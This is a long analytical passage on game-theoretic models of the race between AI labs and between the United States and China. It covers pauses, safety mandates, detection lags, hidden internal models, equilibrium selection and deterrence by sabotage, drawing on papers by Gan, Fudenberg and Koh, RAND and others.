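A forecaster who holds B and C fixed would predict that A's near-stop cuts the risk by 14 percentage points. The equilibrium forecast, which includes B and C's response, is 18 points. Their response adds just 4 points because cutting research from 50% to 35% delays them by only about two months. Both reductions are small compared with the 69 points that a common rule achieves. A causes only a third of the hazard, so even if A became perfectly safe, B and C at full speed would leave the risk at 60%.

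B and C respond because A's withdrawal raises each one's chance of the prize from a third to nearly a half. This has two opposing effects. The contest between them becomes closer, so a month's head start changes the odds more. But each now has more to lose in a catastrophe, because its expected reward rises from 2B to about 2.5B. As a fraction of the expected reward, the gain from arriving a month earlier is

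κΠp(1 − p)/(B + Πp)

which falls from 2.5% to about 2.25%. B and C will then accept a month of delay if it is worth about 7.5%, instead of 8.3%, and so they slow down a little.

With other numbers they could speed up. Gan shows that if one lab slows slightly from a position where all are level, its rivals slow down when

Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up when Π/B is smaller. The threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three, 8 for four and 15 for five. In a two-lab race the rival always slows down. In a five-lab race it does so only if the prize is worth more than 15 times the business that a losing lab keeps. Gan's main case has three labs and Π = 3B, exactly on the boundary, so a tiny slowdown by A would not change B and C's speed at all.

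The response also depends on how much A slows down. If A nearly withdraws from a three-lab race, the same formula implies that the other two labs slow down whenever Π is greater than B. With Π = 2B, they would therefore speed up slightly if A slowed a little, but slow down if A nearly stopped.

UChicago Harris reports a more optimistic result from the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which competitors should slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. But in Gan's model, whether they do depends on two numbers. One of them, Π/B, is hard to estimate because it requires knowing how much of the profit from advanced AI will go to whichever lab leads and how much the others will keep.

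Restraint also reduces a lab's own chance of winning the prize. If A takes 69 months and its rivals about 20, A's chance falls from 33% to about 1%. A would also gain by breaking its promise even if both rivals had made the same one, so Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold.

The response is much larger if two labs are bound. Suppose B and C are held at 0.06% and A is free to choose. If A stayed at 50% research, the risk would be about 39%. But A is so far ahead that it has little to gain from speed. Solving Gan's conditions for A alone gives a best response of about 4% research and a risk of about 17%. A forecaster who held A fixed would therefore be wrong by about 22 points, compared with 4 points when only one lab held back. This suggests that a rule that misses one lab might still achieve most of what a complete rule would, provided that lab knows the others will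 stay slow.

None of the cases of restraint that Gan reports supports Anthropic's argument that one developer pausing alone could increase the risk of catastrophe. But Gan's model cannot test that argument, because it depends on rivals being careless and the labs in the model are all equally careful.

### Safety mandates and the White House Accord

Requiring more safety research has the opposite problem, because labs respond by speeding up capability research. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, and capability research stayed at 50%, Gan's formulas would put the risk at about 46%. But better safety makes speed less dangerous, so labs in the model raise capability research to 75% and the risk falls only to 54%, which cancels about a quarter of the reduction. When Gan instead makes each month of safety research more productive, the labs' response cancels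 between 26% and 34% of the reduction.

A research share of 75% and a safety share of 25% leave nothing for customers. No real lab could afford that for long, but customers bring in no revenue in the model, so labs lose nothing by dropping them. If customers did bring in revenue, labs would probably offset less of the extra safety work.

The White House Accord commits its signatories to audits but does not limit their speed, and Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. Each lab still gains as much from arriving early, so racing labs still stop where a month is worth 8.3%. Making the audits law would not change this. The Accord could still reduce risk by increasing safety effort, but even the 25% safety share, far more than the Accord calls for, leaves a risk of 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce the risk to 4%.

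The conclusion about speed follows from the model's assumptions. The payoff formula doesn't depend on audits, so signing the Accord can't change a lab's best speed. The model also omits what the auditors might find and any agreements on pace that the companies might reach at their regular meetings. Gan's result is a good reason not to assume that audits alone will slow anyone down, but it is not evidence about how the signatories will behave.

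### How much the results depend on the inputs

The race's 18 months and 75% are inputs to the model. Gan took them, along with the number of companies, from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offered them "for the sake of example" and described the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe as highly uncertain.

A fourth number from the same example matters even more. The AI Futures Project supposed that a government limit on risk, with outside assessors judging each company, might cut the 75% to about 40%. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause and uses it to calculate how quickly safety research reduces the hazard. If safety research taught labs nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and labs would not slow down, whether racing or under a common rule.

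With a 25% risk at full speed, a common rule reduces the risk to 4%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan takes the 25% from the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of the chance of an AI takeover by 2100.

Nobody has measured κ either. Gan assumed that racing labs spend 50% on capability research and chose the κ that makes this an equilibrium, so the 50% is an assumption rather than a prediction. If speed counted half as much, the three labs would choose 8% research and face a 49% risk. If it counted twice as much, they would choose 95% and face an 81% risk. For a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes 50% an equilibrium, which is a serious limitation because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this stretch run from 9 to 18 months. With κ kept at 0.075, labs facing a 9-month takeoff would race as fast as they could, and a common rule would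 cut the risk from 77% to 10%.

The model also leaves out foreign labs. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American labs stopped, whereas the common rule adds more than four years to the takeoff. For a rule that bound only American labs, the version that caps the delay at 12 months is more relevant. It leaves a 47% risk, so it achieves about 40% of the unlimited rule's risk reduction. Even this assumes that China's own progress adds no hazard during that year.

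The common rule is also a fixed input to the model, and every lab obeys it. A regulator that wanted domestic companies to win, or that could not see how they used their chips, might choose a weaker rule or fail to enforce it. Even under the rule, a lab that secretly went faster would improve its odds of winning the prize.

Finally, each lab keeps the same research share throughout. Three-quarters of the hazard at full speed comes in the last three months, so a lab would do better to hurry at first and slow down near the end. The AI Futures Project makes the same objection to limiting research to a constant percentage, because most of the extra time comes at low levels of capability, when time is less valuable. A shared rule that tightened as models improved could therefore reduce risk more for the same total delay.

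A lab with a constant share also can't react when a rival pulls ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change their speed at every moment, so each can respond to what the other has done.

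## Developers that watch and respond to each other

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks and models two firms that can see each other stop. Each firm's choice depends on what it has seen and how it expects the other to react.

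### When to stop

In the model, each firm improves its technology at a constant speed until it stops for good, so its level of technology equals the time it has spent developing. Its profits rise with its own level and fall with its rival's. While at least one firm is still developing, a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever can occur with hazard rate λ. Once both have stopped, this risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

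To find out how far the race can go, Fudenberg and Koh imagine a benchmark firm that always treats its rival as frozen at its current level. This is the fixed-input assumption. If the benchmark firm develops for a short extra time dt, all its later profits rise by a small proportion, but it also runs a risk λdt of losing them. It should therefore stop as soon as

∂ log(profit)/∂(own level) ≤ λ

where both firms are at the same level. The discount rate drops out because the gain and the loss apply to the same later profits.

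If firms observe each other perfectly, neither continues past this stopping date in any equilibrium. Suppose both firms have reached it. If one stops, the other sees this and stops too, because it now faces a frozen rival. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping. Each prefers to stop, because continuing would not be worthwhile even against a frozen rival and is worse against one that keeps moving.

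The lower limit is the date at which a monopolist would stop, found by setting the rival's level to zero in the same condition. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never reduces the proportional gain from a firm's own progress, so the last firm still racing has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would.

For example, suppose profit is (1 + own)^0.3 × (1 + rival)^−0.2 and the hazard is 0.05. The stopping condition is

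0.3/(1 + t) = 0.05, so t = 5.

The rival's level does not appear in the condition, so a monopolist would also stop at 5. The two limits are equal, and in every equilibrium both firms stop at 5. By then the probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%. A forecaster who held the rival fixed at any level would predict the date correctly.

The same forecaster would miss what a common rule could achieve. If both firms have to stop on the same date, then with each extra moment of racing a firm gains 0.3/(1 + t) from its own progress and loses 0.2/(1 + t) from its rival's. The firms would then want to stop when the net gain, 0.1/(1 + t), equals 0.05. This happens at t = 1, when the risk is only about 5%.

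The two limits are further apart when firms compete for shares of a market. With one set of values from Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the lower limit is about 1.9 and the upper limit about 3.5, because a firm with an idle rival soon has most of the market and little more to win. The probability of disaster is 44% at the earlier date and 78% at the later one. Holding the rival fixed at the firm's own level gives the upper limit, but equilibrium alone guarantees only that the answer lies between the two limits.

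### When news travels slowly

Suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped keeps losing ground, and the other firm's work keeps endangering both. If the delay is long enough, a firm whose rival is racing may do best to race forever too.

The first example can't show this because its gains from progress shrink towards zero, so stopping eventually becomes worthwhile however slowly the firms learn about each other. Fudenberg and Koh therefore use profits of the form e^(α × own − β × rival), with α = 0.5, β = 0.25, a hazard λ of 1 and a discount rate r of 0.1. With these values, the danger outweighs the gains from the start, and both firms would stop immediately if they could observe each other perfectly.

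As a multiple of current profit, the possible courses are worth:

- both stop at once: 1/r = 10
- both race forever: 1/(r + λ − α + β) ≈ 1.18
- one stops and the other never does: 1/(r + λ + β) ≈ 0.74 to the firm that stopped

If news arrives at rate ω, so that the average lag is 1/ω, a firm that stops first gets

0.74 + (10 − 0.74) × ω/(ω + 1.35).

The last fraction is the probability that the news arrives before a disaster, reduced to allow for discounting and lost profits. Stopping first is better than racing forever if

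ω > rα/(λ − α + β) = 1/15.

If the average lag is longer than 15 units of time, racing forever is an equilibrium, and it leads to disaster with certainty. There are also equilibria in which both firms stop. With a shorter lag, racing stops in finite time in every equilibrium of this example.

Fifteen units is a very long lag, because firms that race survive for only one unit on average. They can tolerate it because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing, so even a small chance of one is attractive. Doubling the discount rate would halve the tolerable lag to 7.5 units, while doubling the hazard would raise it to 35. Slow news alone is therefore a fairly weak reason to expect endless racing between patient firms that take the danger seriously.

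Even when firms learn of each other's moves sooner, each would rather stop second, because it gains a lead in the meantime. Both can therefore pass the upper limit while each waits for the other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under some further conditions, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection lag once that lag is short enough, because waiting then gains a firm very little while each moment of joint delay remains harmful.

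### When a rival may never stop

So far, each firm has been certain that the other will stop when stopping is in its interest. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for a "crazy" rival that never stops. Such a rival is a fixed input, like the "unpaced" Chinese projects in Amodei's warning. The firm doesn't know whether its rival is crazy or a rational player, and it assigns probability p to the rival being rational.

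One of two rational firms can stop first and hope the other follows, or both can stop on a date they both expect. In the second case, each firm is tempted to continue until it learns that the other has actually stopped. Waiting protects a firm against a crazy rival, but it prolongs the danger for both if the rival is rational.

These two decisions give two thresholds for p. The table shows them for the same example.

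| Average detection lag | Only endless racing is an equilibrium if p is below | Stopping first pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 7.9% |

When trust is below the first threshold, both firms race until disaster. Between the two thresholds, all firms stopping at once and all firms racing forever are both equilibria. Above the second threshold, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival is too likely to keep racing, which limits how likely endless racing can be. The middle range disappears when the lag is short.

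Suppose p is 8%. With an average lag of 4, the firms are in the middle zone, and an agreed stopping date could work. Better monitoring that cuts the lag to 2 or 1 makes things worse. Only racing is left, because a firm loses so little by waiting for confirmation that neither would keep to the date. Cutting the lag further, to 0.5, helps because news then travels fast enough for a firm to gain by stopping first.

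Even then, it may not help much. The probability that two rational firms never stop is at most (o*/o)², where o = p/(1 − p) is the odds that a rival is rational and o* is the odds at the second threshold. This upper bound is about 4% when p is 50% and the lag is 2, but it is 97% when p is 8% and the lag is 0.5, which gives almost no guarantee that the firms will stop.

The thresholds are low in this example because stopping is very valuable to patient firms. With a discount rate of 0.5 and a lag of 2, the thresholds rise to 26% and 72%. The existence of the zones is more robust than any of these percentages.

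In the example of labs A and B, inspectors reduced the risk by making B's managers more confident in A. Fudenberg and Koh's result concerns inspectors who only help each lab learn sooner that the other has stopped. Such inspectors could undermine an agreed pause if each lab decided to wait for their report on the other before stopping. Forecasters therefore have to estimate both how much sooner the labs would learn that the other had stopped and how much more they would trust each other beforehand.

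These results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that stopping is permanent. If firms could start again, the upper limit would no longer hold, because threats to resume could support either an earlier stop or a longer race. The second is that the danger ends when development does. If the technology already built stayed dangerous, a firm would compare its gain from progress with λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is how fast the hazard is growing. In the first example the hazard is constant, so λ′ is zero and neither firm would ever stop.

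### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* drops both assumptions. Firms can pause and resume, and their speeds range from 0 to 1. Safety, which covers alignment research and the preparedness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A hazard exists whenever the more capable firm's capability exceeds the safety level, including during a pause.

A firm that follows the racing strategy always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, tied firms advance together at the rate that safety improves. If they are slightly above the safety level, they pause until safety catches up. A firm that is behind races to close the gap, and the leader chooses whether and when to wait for that firm.

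Two cutoffs decide which of these strategies can be an equilibrium. Profits have the same form as before, and the hazard is a constant λ whenever capability exceeds safety. For two tied firms at the safety level, pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) and racing forever is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is worth at least as much if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The other cutoff concerns a leader whose rival always races. If the leader keeps to the safety level for a short time dt, it gives up (1 − g)dt of capability, which lowers all its later profits by a proportion α(1 − g)dt. In return, it avoids a risk λdt of disaster. It therefore gains by slowing down, even on its own, if

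λ > (1 − g)α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing |

If the hazard grows as capability gets further ahead of safety, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the safety level the same value as it has under the growing hazard.

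In the middle region, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do later. Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9, the discount rate is 3, and the leader is at the safety level with a lead of 0.1. The values below are multiples of the leader's initial profit. The paper gives the first and last, and the middle one follows from the model's formulas.

| Leader's choice | What the rival does | Value to the leader |
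|---|---|---|
| Race | Races | 0.345 |
| Pace until the rival catches up | Then paces too | 0.370 |
| Pace until the rival catches up, then race | Races throughout | 0.340 |

The leader should slow down if its rival will pace after catching up, and should race if it won't.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and with a constant hazard of 0.9 racing is no longer an equilibrium. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs responded to extra safety work by speeding up. The results differ because faster safety progress in this model lets a pacing firm advance faster too, so it gives up less by not racing. But the model assumes that no firm has to pay for the safety research. Racing also remains an equilibrium, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, if the hazard rises in proportion to the firms' distance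 above the safety level and does so slowly enough.

A policy that arrives late could also fail with firms that would have paced if it had come earlier. With a constant hazard of 0.9, tied firms following the pacing strategy pause only if they are less than about 0.06 above the safety level, a distance racing firms cover in 0.12 units of time. Past that point, pausing would leave them in danger and without growth for too long, so they keep racing.

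Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever once either one breaks away. This threat works in the middle region but not below the lower cutoff, where racing guarantees a firm more than it gets from pacing, whatever its rival does. As in the prisoner's dilemma, reassuring a firm that its rival will pace is not enough to make it pace there.

### Hidden models

Labs often have stronger models internally than the ones they sell. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals see only deployed models, and profits and hazard also depend only on those. A firm that secretly stops pacing can therefore race for a time L before its rival notices, building a lead of (1 − g)L.

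Take a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other values as before. The model's formula for the value of cheating, if the rival races as soon as it finds out, becomes

0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L)

and pacing is worth 0.4. With no lag, cheating is worth only 0.345, but it overtakes pacing when L reaches about 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6, pacing breaks down at a lag of just 0.09. The less dangerous the firms think racing is, the less secrecy an agreement can survive. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, and below the lower one it can't survive even the shortest.

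The paper suggests that evaluators embedded in labs, such as METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on internal models. This supports the access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September more specifically than a general appeal to openness does, and it implies that access to deployed models alone would achieve little. The calculation leaves out accidents inside a lab because, in this version, an AI model poses no danger until the firm deploys it.

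### Uncertainty about a rival's strength

A developer may know that its rival is still racing without knowing how strong it is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study this in a model of two states that each choose a level of safety once. They build on the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which information about capabilities could make teams less careful, but add luck. If a state's performance is its capability minus its spending on safety, its chance of winning is

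1/(1 + e^(−m × lead))

where the lead is the difference in performance and m is how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 5 and 88% when m is 20.

Publishing both states' capabilities makes them compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but cut safety to get ahead if they turn out to be close. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety gains little, so the first effect is stronger and public information is safer than each state knowing only its own capability. When small leads decide the race, the second effect is stronger. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, the balance switches at m = 6. States that don't know even their own capability are at least as safe as states that know only their own.

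Decisiveness probably rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer of what building a bomb would take. If AI follows this pattern, a rule requiring labs to disclose their capabilities could reduce risk now but increase it near the end of the race. A forecaster who extrapolated from the rule's early effect would then wrongly predict that it would still reduce risk later.

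Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961, it learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Public information would probably have calmed that race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 intensified competition because it showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States put its own satellite into orbit four months later. These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they are weak evidence for the model because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations and judged the size of each gap themselves.

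The gap between rivals also affects what deals they can make. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which a laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The laggard can go back to racing if the leader stops sharing, so the bargain can hold without outside enforcement. But when the prize for coming first is large, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

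### Which equilibrium?

When a model has several equilibria, a forecaster has to add a belief about which one the players will reach. Economists call this belief a selection mechanism. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) defines it as the probability that the players choose each possible outcome, given the conditions they face. For example, when two labs have each promised to slow down if the other does, the forecaster needs a probability π that they pause together.

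A forecaster who has no such belief can still bound the probability of each outcome. As *Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification* (2019) explains for two firms deciding whether to enter a market, an outcome is at least as likely as the conditions under which it is the only equilibrium. Suppose a forecaster of the racing and pacing game thinks the hazard is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, and treats racing and pacing as the only possible outcomes. With cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, there is a 25% chance that only racing is an equilibrium, a 25% chance that both are, and a 50% chance that only pacing is. The probability of pacing is therefore between 50% and 75%.

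Let c be the probability that the firms pace when both outcomes are equilibria. A policy that raises the speed of safety research from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5, with this effect:

| | Probability of pacing | If c = 0 | If c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 50% + 25% × c | 50% | 75% |
| With the policy | 75% + 12.5% × c | 75% | 87.5% |

If c stays the same, the policy adds between 12.5 and 25 percentage points. But the policy might change what the firms expect of each other, and so change c, in which case the effect could be anything from zero to 37.5 points. Holding c constant treats it as a fixed input, even though both firms are modeled as players.

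Researchers often avoid the problem of multiple equilibria by studying only some of them. Canen and Song (2019), in *Counterfactual Analysis under Partial Identification Using Locally Robust Refinement*, point out that this choice can be hard to justify. They suggest favouring versions of a model whose predictions change little when the rule for selecting an equilibrium changes slightly. That makes a forecast more robust, but doesn't show which equilibrium real labs would reach.

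Experiments can provide some evidence about c. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people played in pairs for nine rounds on average. Unsafe development moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more in each round. The player with the most steps won a prize of 100, but could then lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe. The experimenters set the maximum probability, x, at 10%, 60% or 90%.

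If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, the average payoff against a safe rival is 59 for staying safe and 121.6(1 − x) for being unsafe, so staying safe is better if x is above 51.5%. Against an unsafe rival, the payoffs fall to 5.4 and 68(1 − x), so staying safe is better only if x is above 92.1%. Mutual unsafe play is therefore the only equilibrium when x is 10%. When x is 60% or 90%, mutual safety and mutual unsafe play are both equilibria.

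From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when x was 10%, and 56% of the time when x was 60% or 90%. When the game had two equilibria, participants on average settled on neither, and when the only equilibrium was unsafe, they often still chose safe development. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the rival had just made one. Participants whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

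The equilibria also depend on which strategies the modeller allows. If players can copy their rival's last move, the only equilibrium at 90% is for both to start safe and then copy. Yet participants chose unsafe moves about as often at 90% as at 60%, where that strategy was not an equilibrium. They were playing for small bonuses and risked only their own earnings, so the percentages are weak evidence about AI labs. But if labs also respond mainly to each other's latest move, their first actions after an announced slowdown will be a better guide to c than any calculation of their payoffs.

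## The United States and China as players

To forecast how China would respond if the United States slowed its AI development, an analyst has to decide which game the two governments are playing. The game depends on how each government ranks the possible outcomes and on what it believes about the other's ranking. Outsiders can't observe these rankings or beliefs directly, so analysts who agree about the technology can still make opposite forecasts.

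### Three games

Suppose each state can either race or hold back. The table ranks the four outcomes for one state, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The other state's ranking is the same with the roles swapped.

| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races and the other holds back | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 1 |
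| It holds back and the other races | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Chicken is named after two drivers speeding towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

Suppose the United States holds back and China's leaders are certain it is sincere. In the prisoner's dilemma, China races, as it would have anyway. In the assurance game, China holds back too. In chicken, China races, though it would have held back if its leaders had been certain that the United States would race. The United States still prefers holding back to racing too.

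A forecaster who treats Chinese racing as a fixed input is therefore right if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but too pessimistic if it is an assurance game. If the game is chicken, the forecaster could miss the main drawback of American restraint, which is that it encourages China to race.

### The prize and the danger

Two of these games appear in a model from RAND. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two states that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. States that choose the same pace are equally likely to win, but a state that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is less than half.

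If its rival holds back, a state gets (A + B)/2 by holding back too, and (1 − x)A + xB − c by accelerating. It does better to accelerate if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the gain from speed. If it is larger than c, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, they are in an assurance game. For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 25%, so that the gain from speed is 20. The payoffs for two values of c are:

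| Outcome for one state | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| It holds back alone | 30 | 10 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is an assurance game. A policy can also change the game by making defeat less harmful. If the winner shared enough of the benefits to raise B to 70, the gain from speed would fall to 7.5, and even a cost of 10 would be enough to make this an assurance game.

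The model rules out chicken because the danger is the same whether one state accelerates or both do, so once one has accelerated, the other loses nothing by following. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second accelerating state might add to the risk. If the harm in the example were 10 with one accelerating state and 40 with two, a state would get 20 by joining the race and 30 by holding back alone, which would make the game chicken.

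They also study a version in which AGI may arrive in any of many rounds. Two states agree to hold back, and if one breaks the agreement, both accelerate from the next round on. The cheat therefore has an advantage for only one round. Leaving out what the states earn from AI along the way, the agreement can last if

c > (chance that AGI arrives in a given round) × (0.5 − x)(A − B).

If the cost is 10 and the gain from speed is 20, the agreement can last as long as that chance is below 50%, even though a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. A round is the time a state needs to notice cheating and respond, so the detection lag matters for states as it does for firms. The condition also implies that an agreement that holds while AGI is distant could fail as AGI gets close.

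In a second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but sabotage each other instead. Repeated play makes the competition worse, as do the prospect of AI-designed "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse and loss of control. The two RAND papers differ on the effect of repetition, but in both, a large enough shared danger makes cooperation possible.

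### How much danger is enough?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms-control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because falling months behind could mean never catching up. The commentator Hunter Ash has argued that deterrence could work only if the probability of doom were well above 50%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, quotes both and responds with a simple model.

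If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both get 0. If somebody builds it, there is a probability q of a catastrophe that costs everyone D, and otherwise the winner gains W. Building alone is then worth (1 − q)W − qD. This is negative, which makes the game an assurance game, if

q > W/(W + D).

Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good should therefore see an assurance game once q exceeds 10%. Ash's threshold of 50% is correct only if a catastrophe would be exactly as bad as winning would be good. Amodei and Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more.

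The loser's payoff doesn't appear in the condition, so the fear of losing can't turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. But that payoff does affect how sure a state must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. If W is 1, D is 9, q is 20% and the loser's payoff is −1, a state should hold back if it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. That threshold rises to 62% if the loser's payoff is −3, or to 81% if the payoff stays at −1 but q falls to 12%. Aschenbrenner may therefore be right that an agreement would be fragile even if the race is not a prisoner's dilemma.

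The essay also assumes the world can stay as it is if both sides refrain, but in the RAND model somebody always develops AGI and restraint only makes it safer. A leader who expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, or who hopes it will cure ageing in time, may not value a joint pause at zero.

These models treat the two sides as equally strong. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* adds a front-runner and a laggard, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Besides "Trust", which is the assurance game, it finds three possible situations:

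- In "Safe Harmony", both states fear catastrophe so much that they pause.
- In "Preemption", both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In "Subversion", the front-runner pauses, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races.

The estimated size of the American lead therefore helps determine which game the two countries are playing. Washington's main worry is Subversion if China is far behind and Preemption if the two are level. A joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain a smaller advantage, and doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence can also help sustain it.

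The paper argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. It cites open letters from researchers and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. American opinion could change the US government's goals, but it is weak evidence about how Chinese leaders rank the outcomes. If Chinese leaders put q at 5% while American leaders put it at 20%, and both think catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, China is better off racing whatever the United States does. American leaders who know this will race too, even though they would prefer a joint pause.

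### Deterrence by sabotage

States can also interfere with each other's projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, by going as far as strikes on data centres. A state that expects this has little reason to try.

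In terms of the RAND model, the threat of sabotage reduces the gain from developing AI faster. Root also predicts sabotage, but treats it as the bad outcome of a prisoner's dilemma. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states benefit from the threat because they seldom have to carry it out.

A state might not carry out its threat to attack a rival's AI project, and the final stages of the standoff resemble a game of chicken. The state with the project hopes its rival will not risk an attack that could start a war, while the rival hopes the project will stop. If neither gives way, both may get their worst outcome. The proposal tries to reduce this danger with clear rules of escalation, data centres far from cities and better inspection. Each side must still detect a dangerous project in time, which is harder if the breakthrough is a new algorithm instead of a new building.

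### Misreading a rival

Political scientists call it a security dilemma when one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. Abraham and colleagues note that this is especially likely when outsiders can't tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. AI fits the description well, since the same data centre can be used to serve customers, design weapons or train a stronger model.

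Suppose both governments are in an assurance game, so each would prefer a joint pause but will hold back only if it is at least 44% sure that the other will too. Suppose also that American officials think there is a 60% chance that China's leaders would race whatever happened. They can then be at most 40% confident of Chinese restraint, so they race. Chinese officials reason the same way, and each side sees the other's new data centres as proof that it was right. But a frightened government that would prefer a joint pause builds the same data centres as one determined to win, so the amount of building is weak evidence of which kind of government it is. A verifiable offer to stop would be a better test.

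It's not clear that China's government is racing to AGI. Some Chinese companies plainly want to build very powerful systems. Soon after a public call for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, critics pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. The government has put more emphasis on using AI. Under its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, it aims for 70% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Abraham and colleagues also cite evidence that the United States may be focusing on frontier models and China on spreading them through the economy.

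In AI 2027's scenario, China's leaders begin to recognize the importance of AGI in mid-2026. In July 2026, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that China's leaders probably didn't take loss of control very seriously and probably thought that time was on their side. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Xi Jinping has since mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, and adds that outsiders can't easily tell how to interpret this.

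If China is not racing yet, American policy could start the race. In *winning arms races*, Gwern points out that winning is easy when only one side is racing, and asks what the United States would do next if it demonstrated an AGI and Xi declared a national emergency in response. A forecaster who assumed from the start that China was racing as fast as it could would see no such risk in an American sprint.

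### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published a proposal for ending the race in July 2026. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction and, according to 80,000 Hours, puts the chance that something like it happens at 5–20%.

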